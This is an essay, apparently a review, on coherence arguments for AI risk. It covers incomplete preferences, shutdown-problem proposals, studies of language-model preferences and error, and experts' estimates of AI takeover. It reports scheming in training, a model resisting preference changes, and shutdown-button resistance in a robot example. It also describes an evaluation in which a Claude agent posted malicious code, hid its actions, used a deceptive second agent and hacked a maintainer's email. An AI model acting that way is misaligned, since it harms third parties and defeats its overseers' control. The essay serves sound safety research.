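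Several people suspected that the policy makes preferences complete anyway. If an agent takes the egg over the album and always honours that decision, it may look from the outside as if it prefers the egg. Thornley replied that after this choice the agent has to treat the egg as better than a slightly worse album, but may still have no preference between the egg and a slightly better album. He admitted that an agent that had made a wide enough range of choices would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though this might take a very long time or never happen.

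Another critic argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether an agent's preferences are internally complete. Thornley replied that nobody can use coherence to predict an agent's behaviour without first specifying what its preferences are about, a problem that had troubled Ngo. Thornley argued that once someone has specified this, they can also tell from the agent's behaviour whether its preferences have gaps.

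### Wentworth's pizza contract

The most developed reply came from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who used to hold a view close to Thornley's. In 2019, he had argued that a financial market has incomplete preferences and still can't be exploited. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he wrote that Soares had convinced him that this was wrong. The two had talked after a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, and Soares wrote up their conversation as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*.

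In Wentworth's example, he and his friend David share a pizza. They get a few chances to exchange it for another, and either can veto an exchange.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They have no preference between mushroom and anchovy, because John vetoes the exchange in one direction and David vetoes it in the other. They also have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the same value to all three toppings, and the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

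Because of the vetoes, a pair with a mushroom pizza will refuse to exchange it for anchovy, even if they could then exchange the anchovy for pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. Wentworth proposes a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy with some probability, and David does the same with his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. If the contract moves ten percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, mushroom becomes ten points less likely and pepperoni ten points more likely, so each of them gains 0.1 units of expected utility. After the contract, neither has a veto that conflicts with a single ranking.

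Wentworth concluded that any system with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to complete them, by a contract with itself or by self-modification. His argument makes Yudkowsky's remark about free money concrete and returns to Omohundro's idea that an AI would repair itself.

Thornley replied that the pair lose out because they follow a rule of accepting only trades that are immediate improvements, which he had already criticized in a footnote to his own post. Two people who could foresee that pepperoni would be offered would accept the anchovy and then trade it for the pepperoni, without needing a contract. If they couldn't foresee the offer, they wouldn't notice that they had missed anything, so they would feel no pressure to change.

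Wentworth's argument therefore requires an agent that is short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it signs the contract. He acknowledged this and suggested that the foresight could come from outside the agent, either from a designer or the training process. Thornley accepted that this was possible and said he was still trying to work out whether training would tend to remove gaps. If it did, he said, that would be a fact about training and not a consequence of the coherence argument.

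He also showed that completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent has a gap between A and B, and chooses A with probability *p*. Half the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and half the time, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The chance that it misses an improved version of what it chose is

0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is. A designer who made it always choose A would gain nothing. The contract helps only if some opportunities are more common than others, though in the real world they usually will be.

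Wentworth's argument is also limited because some exchanges can't be reversed. One commenter imagined John and David dying on an island as a rescue boat with room for one approaches. Neither would agree to give up his place, and whoever lost it couldn't recover the loss in a later trade.

Sami Petersen formalized Thornley's side of the argument in an August 2023 post called *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He described a rule for choosing that keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from pursuing dominated strategies. Wentworth had worried that arguments like Thornley's rely on small, simple decision trees, but Petersen pointed out that his results assume nothing about how large or complicated the trees are. The philosopher Adam Bales, who commented on a draft of Thornley's post, also concluded in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the argument from exploitation to expected-utility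 maximization fails, but thought that the way it fails is a useful guide to modelling advanced AI.

By the end of these exchanges, Wentworth had changed his mind about incomplete preferences, and Thornley had revised his policy and become less sure about transitivity. Nobody reported changing a probability of catastrophe. Thornley warned against reading too much into his post, writing that AI trained in the standard way might still maximize expected utility for reasons other than coherence, and that AI that doesn't can still be dangerous.

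### Gaps as a way to keep the off switch working

Thornley cared about completeness mainly because, if advanced AI can have lasting preferential gaps, developers might be able to use one to solve the shutdown problem. He thought safety researchers had overlooked this possibility because they accepted the coherence argument and so assumed that an agent with incomplete preferences couldn't last.

He had also proved theorems about why the problem is hard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes one that assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and plans by working backwards from the end. Under these assumptions, the agent compares what will happen if the shutdown button is pressed with what will happen if it isn't, and tries to bring about whichever it prefers, much like the utility maximizers that MIRI's researchers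 had studied.

An agent would avoid this problem if it had no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. This has to be a preferential gap, which persists when one option is slightly improved, rather than indifference, which any small improvement would turn into a preference. Thornley therefore proposes training AI to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a good week of work to a bad week, and a good month to a bad month, but would have a preferential gap between any week and any month.

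Suppose a robot makes one cup of coffee if its owner shuts it down early and nine if not, and each is equally likely. For the price of one cup, it could disable the button and cut the chance of shutdown to 1%. A robot that maximizes expected cups compares

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5 with 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.92

and disables the button. Thornley's robot compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Disabling the button would give it no cups instead of one in a short run and eight instead of nine in a long run. It is worse off in both, so it leaves the button alone. It still has a reason to make good coffee for as long as it is on.

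In 2025 Thornley presented this as a defence for when others fail. Developers could try to give an AI exactly the right goals, or at least a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human preferences, since even what counts as resisting depends partly on what people want. The length of a run is much simpler. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reaches a similar view using a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences. One of its conditions is that the robot's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on each other.

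Wentworth had called Thornley's proposal excellent when it was an entry in an alignment contest, but he wrote "So much for that idea" in light of his own argument. An AI with an incentive to complete its preferences may lose the gap in them that keeps it from interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley's robot doesn't obviously have that incentive, because it plans ahead. But a training process that rewards results over a whole run might favour staying on, so developers would have to design the rewards with care. Thornley thought the approach promising, and said that forthcoming experiments by him and his co-authors supported this.

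If the proposal worked, it would reduce the risk directly, whereas refuting the coherence argument only removes a reason for expecting the risk. It would improve the odds of one of Yudkowsky's two ways to survive, in which an AI with the wrong goals accepts correction. In Carlsmith's terms, it would make practically PS-aligned systems easier to build. As a made-up example, suppose someone puts the risk at 10%, gives the proposal a 20% chance of working and being adopted by every developer who matters, including reckless ones, and thinks it would then remove 90% of the risk. Their estimate would fall to 10% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9), or 8.2%.

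### Preferences in language models

Other researchers began to measure how consistent existing AI systems are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two events and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order in case a model favoured the first option.

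They then fitted a utility to each event. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns a distance into a probability. If the means are one unit apart and each variance is a half, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

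The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of events formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. Larger models also gave gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires. In another test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

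These findings support part of the coherence argument's conclusion. Nobody trained the models to fit a utility function, yet their answers fit one more closely as the models became more capable. This counts against the view that the answers are inconsistent. It is weaker evidence that the models pursue goals, since a model can rank 500 events consistently without doing anything to bring them about.

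Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs of danger and found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles Omohundro's drive to preserve goals, though the researchers note that it doesn't show that the models actively resist changes. Larger models also tended to dislike outcomes in which AI gained power by force. Models' preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't increase with model size.

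The study barely tests completeness. It counts a model as closer to complete if the model answers more decisively and gives the same answer when the wording changes. But someone who has to say "egg" or "album" may give the same answer every time without ranking the two. If she says "egg" half the time, she could be indifferent between them or have no ranking of them at all.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes the usual way to tell these apart, the small improvement test, which Thornley uses when he adds a dollar to the egg. It also notes that the standard economic method of inferring preferences from choices assumes completeness. To run the test on a language model, a researcher would find two events it wavers between, slightly improve one, and check whether the model firmly prefers the improved version to the original but still wavers between the improved version and the other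 event. If this happened whichever event was improved, the formula above couldn't fit the answers, because the firm preferences require narrow bell curves and the continued wavering requires wide ones. The good fit is therefore some evidence against widespread gaps of this kind, but none against gaps in which a model always happens to choose the same way.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a "completeness index", the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. A model that always replies "A" or "B" gets a perfect score regardless of any gaps in its preferences, so the index does not supply the missing measurement of whether those preferences are complete.

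Other work from 2026 found less consistency. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate what a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $10. The models' answers violated rules like this one, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't show that their own goals are inconsistent.

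*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model's choices may be inconsistent because it has several rankings, each consistent, and uses different ones on different occasions. Combining the rankings can produce cycles that none of them contains. For example, if a model uses three rankings equally often, and they put three options in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and will choose B over C and C over A equally often.

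This resembles a suggestion from the comments on Thornley's post that an agent with gaps in its preferences acts as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function, then followed it until the end of the game. Thornley thought the idea roughly matched a known theorem. Under this suggestion, the agent prefers one option to another only if all its rankings agree, and has a gap wherever they differ. A model with several rankings could therefore have incomplete preferences or merely inconsistent ones, depending on whether it sticks to one ranking through a series of choices, which forced choices between isolated pairs don't test.

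### Random errors and the "hot mess"

The most widely discussed measurement uses "incoherence" in a sense that has nothing to do with preferences. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave the same tasks to a model many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts:

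error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose error comes entirely from variance.

The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers compared a model's long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were much less consistent, although about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer is not the whole explanation.

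Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task, imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this to mean that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. They predict that failures of advanced AI will often resemble industrial accidents, and that consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely.

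If they are right, the finding matters more for what Carlsmith calls execution coherence than for the VNM axioms. A takeover plan might need thousands of steps, and an AI whose mistakes accumulate could fail to complete it. But the measure is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance halves from 0.10 to 0.05, error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% even though total error falls by three quarters.

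Inconsistent answers to hard questions are also compatible with a stable goal. A chess player who wants to win every game may still make different mistakes in each one. And since larger models became more consistent on questions that were easy for them, a more capable AI might be consistent on many tasks that were too hard for the models in the study.

Averaging o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 attempts reduced the variance in proportion to group size and left the bias unchanged. The researchers point out that an AI acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, though it could still compare many plans before it acts. A larger reasoning budget also made most models slightly more consistent.

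Hägele and colleagues also used tasks with clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives were close to what the designers intended. The arguments for catastrophe mostly concern cases where training rewards the wrong thing. The researchers expect the pattern to reverse in those cases. As AI becomes more capable and its other errors shrink, the gap between the training objective and the intended one would account for most of the remaining errors.

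## 2022–2026: What later estimates rest on

Two of the best-known forecasters of AI catastrophe raised their estimates while philosophers were arguing about incomplete preferences, and neither gave coherence as a reason. Carlsmith went from 5% to above 10%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, went from a 22% chance of an AI takeover to "something like a coin flip" within three years if development continues as fast as possible.

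### Carlsmith's higher estimate and the chance of scheming

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, the same event and date as in his 2021 report. He didn't publish new probabilities for the six premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think were more likely.

A year later, his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* gave a reason to suspect that many people's estimates are too low. He expected superhuman AI to frighten him much more once he could see it up close. Someone who expects to be more worried later has a reason to be more worried now, because a consistent estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates they might hold later. Suppose a person puts the risk at 2% but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evidence will eventually persuade them it is 40%.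 Even if every other possible future would persuade them that the risk is zero, the average is 0.25 × 40%, or 10%, so 2% is too low. By the same rule, people who expect to find that their fears were exaggerated have a reason to be less worried now. This is a consistency requirement, like those in coherence arguments, but it applies to the forecaster and has no bearing on what AI will want.

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, also from 2023, estimates the probability of one kind of alignment failure. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training because this will help it gain power later. He thought there was about a 25% chance that developers would produce a schemer if they used baseline machine-learning methods to train goal-directed AI sophisticated enough to scheme. The chance of a catastrophe could be much lower, since people might detect the schemer or it might be too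 weak to do much harm.

Part of Carlsmith's case is a rough count of possible goals. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips and an AI that wants to prove theorems forever both have a reason to pass their tests, so a test can't distinguish them from an AI that wants to help. If many more goals lead to scheming than to sincere good behaviour, training might easily produce a schemer. Carlsmith also saw reasons for comfort. A schemer has to do extra reasoning about how to look good, which may make it worse at its tasks, and scheming may not be a good way to gain power.

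Carlsmith's report comes closest to a coherence argument where he distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness from "messy". A cleanly goal-directed AI keeps its goals separate from the machinery that pursues them, much as Omohundro expected a self-improving system to store its utility function apart from its beliefs. A messy one is more like a person, with a tangle of habits and desires. Some arguments for scheming are stronger if AI is clean, because training could then replace one goal with another without changing anything else. But Carlsmith doesn't argue that an AI would have to become clean to avoid losses, so his 25% estimate doesn't explicitly rely on the coherence argument.

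In 2025 Carlsmith restated the case for catastrophe in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad co-edited. The chapter has the same six premises and the same date as the 2021 report. Thorstad quotes the chapter's definition of misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with an AI's objectives. That definition doesn't require the objectives to be consistent, so the grade of Carlsmith's estimate stays the same.

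### Goals learned from hard tasks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. They give no date. They also helped Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues write *The Problem* (2025), a separate statement of MIRI's case. In it, the group calls human extinction "the expected outcome" under much the same condition. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI is very likely to have goals and very likely to have the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. They also think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this, so their overall estimate of the risk must be lower than their estimate for a world that builds superintelligence.

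Shah had asked people who warn about goal-directed AI to say why they expect it. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does so in *Resources for Chapter 3*, which argues that building AI capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make it want things. To "want" something here means to steer reliably towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, and doesn't require feelings. Suppose a company trains AI agents on projects that last a month. Servers will fail, instructions will turn out to be ambiguous and suppliers will say no. The agents that finish will be those that keep looking for another way, and training will reinforce whatever made them do so.

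This is the explanation Yudkowsky gave Ngo in 2021, without the trades of apples for oranges. It doesn't mention dominated strategies or the VNM axioms, and an agent could pursue its projects very persistently but have gaps in its other preferences. Its weak point is that the wanting may not last. An agent could finish a month's work by repeatedly choosing a sensible next step towards a goal in its instructions, then drop that goal when the instructions change. Such an agent wants things in the supplement's sense, but it wouldn't behave well for years while waiting for a chance to take over.

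An AI that wants things is also harmless if it wants the right ones. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses this in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 4*, the chapter covers questions such as how training a neural network differs from natural selection and why training wouldn't simply remove unhelpful wants. These questions are about how training generalizes, and they can't be answered with a theorem about consistent preferences.

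The supplement's discussion of the shutdown problem also uses utility functions. Scaling an AI's utilities so that it expects as much from being shut down as from its task works only until its expectations change. If a coffee robot expects a utility of 10 from either outcome and then spills the milk, it may expect only 7 from the task, which gives it a reason to get someone to press the shutdown button. Each fix in the discussion leads to another problem. The discussion assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility, as MIRI's earlier papers on corrigibility did. Someone who rejects the coherence argument can accept every step and still doubt that the discussion describes the systems people will build.

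Coherence arguments are therefore *background support* for the book's forecast, as they were for Yudkowsky's earlier statements. The forecast depends on them less than those statements did, because the supplement gives an argument, based on training, that AI will want things.

Experiments have given that argument only mixed support. The supplement cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed, and describes this as something informed people had predicted since the 2000s. But when other researchers repeated the test on more models, many equally capable ones didn't resist, and lack of ability mostly didn't explain why. If a tendency to protect goals came automatically with capability, models of similar ability should have behaved more alike. MIRI's researchers can answer that their prediction is about much more capable systems, but that makes the prediction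 harder to test in time.

### From 22% to a coin flip

In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave separate figures for three outcomes that people often treat as one, any of which could be quoted as his "probability of doom". He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from AI that people build and 7% from later AI that those systems build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of building powerful AI, with nearly half of that from causes other than takeover, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period. He didn't derive these figures, and he warned that they changed from day to day.

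Christiano's warnings of November 2026 are about takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of a lecture in Toronto in which he described a "high risk" of takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it. His coin-flip estimate assumed development at full speed, and he hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow it down.

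A week later Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked Christiano about the next six to twelve months. He answered that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that the figure was significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, which makes the answer sound more exact than it was, since Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude.

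He also told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If a takeover that soon would need superintelligence, then

P(takeover within a year) = 1/3 × P(takeover | superintelligence)

and a risk above 10% on the left means a risk above 30% once superintelligence exists. The coin flip implies at least 50% for takeover within three years of full-speed development, given superintelligence in that time. Both are higher than his 22% from 2023, so he seems to have become more worried about what superintelligence would do as well as about how soon it would arrive, though his figures are too rough to separate the two changes with any confidence.

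Christiano talked mostly about speed when he discussed his change of mind. Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him on his main short-term worry, that AI is doing more and more AI research and could speed it up dramatically. Mowshowitz adds that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano also worried that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it and carry on.

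Speed doesn't explain why AI would want to take over, but Christiano and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton offered an explanation in Toronto, which Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. They said that training rewards AI for high scores, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that AI systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people got in its way, the agent tried to hide what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user to persuade them that its request was reasonable, and hacked the email of the code's maintainer.

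Soares had predicted something like this when he argued that an AI trained to get round obstacles would treat people's interference as one more obstacle. The agent needed a goal and a lot of persistence, but not complete or transitive preferences, and nothing in the account suggests that it had them. However, its goal was to finish the challenge that its testers had set, which is very different from wanting to run the world.

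Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that AI trained on diverse tasks with human feedback will by default become a forward-looking agent that maximizes its reward "by any means". Those means would include taking control of the people who give the rewards. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI would use any means. An AI that wanted high scores but also disliked deceiving people might cheat on an easy test and refuse to do anything worse. A coherence argument wouldn't settle which kind of AI would result from training, since both could be perfectly consistent.

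In Christiano's stated reasons, then, the coherence argument has no role. His figures are also untraceable, meaning that no published calculation leads to them.

### Other figures without a derivation

In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. He judged the models of the time to be low-risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Hinton. He said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the "existential threat" was more than 50%. The statements are worded differently and only one is dated, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither comes with reasoning that a reader could check.

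In 2023, AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group, asked about such an outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so a consistent forecaster could not give it the higher probability. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread among researchers, but poor evidence for any particular figure.

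| Who and when | Figure | Event and date | Stated grounds | Can readers trace the number? | Role of the coherence argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | The six premises of 2021 | Partly, as he published no new probabilities for them | No stated role |
| Carlsmith, 2023 | About 25% | Training produces a schemer, given AI able to scheme; no date | Many goals would motivate scheming | Untraceable | No stated role |
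| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover; no date | A breakdown by type of outcome | Untraceable | No stated role |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No number, but close to certain | Extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's; no date | Hard tasks teach AI to want things, and training gives it the wrong wants | Untraceable | Background support |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover within three years at full speed | Rapid progress, weak security and training that rewards high scores | Untraceable | No stated role |
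| Christiano, 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within a year | The same | Untraceable | No stated role |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within a decade | A personal judgement | Untraceable | No stated role |
| Hinton, as quoted in 2025 | 10% | Extinction within 20 years | A figure he would give governments | Untraceable | No stated role |
| Hinton, 2024 | Above 50% | "Existential threat"; no date | A personal judgement | Untraceable | No stated role |
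| AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10% | Extinction or similar loss of power; no date | None | Untraceable | No stated role |

### What divides the experts

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind such differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came through the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after reading a short passage about AI. These are some of the answers from before the reading:

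| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
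| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think the risks are overstated, AI won't have goals of its own, and we can switch it off. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect self-preservation drives and to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

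The averages suggest that some of these beliefs matter more than others. Safety researchers and academics are only 0.36 points apart on self-preservation, the belief closest to Omohundro's drives, but 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn AI off. An academic can apparently expect AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and still expect people to stay in control. Similarly, the superforecasters mostly accepted that misaligned planners were coming but doubted that the result would be a disaster. The comparison between safety researchers and academics is fragile because there may have been only seven safety researchers. Each of their averages is a value that seven people's answers would produce.

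The nine statements don't mention utility functions or consistency, but another part of the survey bears on them indirectly. Field asked respondents how well they knew various ideas, and 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. (This conflicts with the paper's abstract, which puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%.) People who don't know that idea are unlikely to have based a probability on the more specialized argument that AI will maximize expected utility. NeurIPS authors also took part in the AI Impacts survey, so the same is probably true of many of its respondents.

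The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Field infers that researchers should start by explaining these concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, and a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

### Counting the ways to survive

In 2025 the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne proposed a method that doesn't start from a theory of how AI will think. Their *AI Survival Stories* asks what could save humanity, and treats each answer as a layer of protection:

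- *Technical plateau* (T): scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau* (C): humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI.
- *Alignment* (A): extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight* (O): people can reliably detect and disable AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four to fail. Writing ¬ for "not",

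P(doom) = P(¬T) × P(¬C | ¬T) × P(¬A | ¬T, ¬C) × P(¬O | ¬T, ¬C, ¬A)

Someone who knows nothing about the four layers might give each a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, which makes the risk 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. This illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the risk. It is also open to Soares's objection to Carlsmith's report, that the answer mostly reflects the number of steps.

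Coherence arguments could affect only the last two layers, alignment and oversight. Someone who gave each of the four layers a 50% chance of failing would put the risk at 6.25%. If they stopped believing that competent AI must resist correction, and lowered the chances of failure for alignment and oversight to 40% each, their estimate would fall to 4%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the layers depend on each other more than the formula suggests. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that kind of oversight needs aligned AI. Suppose half of the hope for oversight is of this kind. Once alignment has failed, that half disappears, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%. The risk becomes

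0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

which is half as high again. Grossi adds that a ban on powerful AI would itself be a crude kind of oversight. Dividing the hope for oversight equally among methods that need aligned AI, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither leaves a one-in-six chance that it works after both have failed, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

Cappelen and his colleagues could answer that the formula already uses the chance that oversight fails *given* that alignment has failed, so a careful person would have taken this into account. They would be right about the formula, and Grossi's calculation is better read as a warning against entering 50% by default. The calculation also relies on treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial.

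The list of layers may also be incomplete. Adding a fifth for "some other way to survive", with a 50% chance of failing, halves the risk to 3.1%. Splitting that fifth layer into four separate survival stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, lowers the risk to 0.4%. Grossi concludes that there may be no sensible number, or even range, for doom as a whole. The estimates run from 0.4% to 10.4%, a factor of more than 25, without any new information about AI.

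Grossi's last objection is that attempts to strengthen one layer can weaken another. Suppose an accident frightens governments into restricting AI research, and its funding disappears, but a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then have to oversee it with outdated methods. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors. Multiplying a chain of probabilities leaves this effect out, because a failed ban counts only as a missing layer and not as something that weakens the next one.

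### Whether the usefulness of power is enough

Without coherence arguments, the claim that misaligned AI would try to take over relies heavily on instrumental convergence, which Thorstad thinks can't support it. The case for catastrophe requires that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue something like power to such an extent that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad examines two defenses of this claim and finds neither strong enough. He sets aside doubts about whether AI will maximize expected utility, so his objections would apply even if the coherence argument were sound.

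One defence is that AI will be misaligned and that misaligned AI will want control. Thorstad's main answer is that misalignment comes in degrees and nobody has shown it will be extreme. This applies to Carlsmith's examples. Thorstad also argues that the classic stories assume a machine with a primitive grasp of its instructions. In Stuart Russell's, an AI that must cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with only that aim, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He makes a similar point about an AI that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. That was a simple agent in a simple game, and any current language model can explain why it was a mistake.

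This is weaker than it looks, because understanding what people want is different from wanting it. The AI in Carlsmith's example, which behaves well in exchange for bananas, understands its trainers perfectly. The Claude agent in Christiano's example could presumably have explained why people shouldn't deceive software maintainers, but it deceived them anyway. However, it did so to complete one task, and Thorstad is right that no known case of misalignment comes close to a willingness to disempower everyone.

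The other defence is a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues about keeping options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of two places it prefers. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The general theorem is that, for any set of rewards, avoiding shutdown is best in at least as many of these arrangements as shutting down is. Turner and colleagues suggested that agents would also tend to gather resources at others' expense.

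Thorstad makes three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, so it explains why people might be unable to stop an AI that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Second, Turner's "power" is the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent can seek for a purpose such as saving whales. Third, it isn't obvious that disempowering people keeps options open. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that it could close some off by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

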